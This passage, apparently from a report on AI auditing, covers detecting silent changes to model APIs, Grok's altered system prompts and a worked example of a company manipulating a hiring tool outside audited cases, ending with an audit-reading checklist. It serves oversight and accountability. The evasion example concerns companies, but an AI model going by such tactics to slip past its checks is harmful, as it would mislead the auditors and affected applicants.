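An honest audit can become outdated quickly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 language model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. Their test sends a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and tracks the probabilities of the first word of the answer. It can detect a single step of further training and costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. It can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so an alarm is a reason to investigate or repeat the audit.

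Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the model's output probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes to a model from its text alone, using prompts for which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that even a tiny change to the model can change its answer. The paper demonstrates the method on 131 endpoints.

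Changing a model's configuration can matter as much as replacing the model. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot on X, had three incidents involving an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A hash of the model's weights wouldn't have revealed any of these changes.

A company could also deliberately keep its answers to the audited cases and change the rest. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much manipulation this allows. Suppose that groups X and Y have 1,000 people each, and that 200 of X and 120 of Y pass. The company could widen the gap in pass rates with 920 changes, by passing the 800 rejected X applicants and rejecting the 120 successful Y applicants. An audit of 200 people could block at most 200 of these changes, and the other 720 would raise the gap from 0.08 to 0.80. This example shows the limit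 of what an audit can guarantee rather than a likely outcome, since no employer would want such a tool. A larger audit would block more changes, but to block them all it would have to cover all 920 people whose results could widen the gap.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions no longer apply. For a hiring tool, the conditions might include the model version, the cut-off and the type of job. Under New York's law, an audit is valid for a year, during which a vendor could update its tool many times.

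### A checklist for reading an audit report

1. Which model version and settings did the auditor test, and how did the auditor confirm that they were the ones in use?
2. Whose data did the auditor use, from what period, and how much of it came from the organisation named on the report?
3. Who selected the records? A random draw by the auditor is much better evidence than a file the company prepared.
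4. Does the number of records match an independent count, and does the report explain the difference?
5. How many people had no recorded race or sex, and how many of them did the tool pass?
6. Did the auditor compare the answers with those that real users received?
7. Who chose and paid the auditor, and could the company edit or block the report?
8. What changes would make the findings out of date, and who is watching for them?
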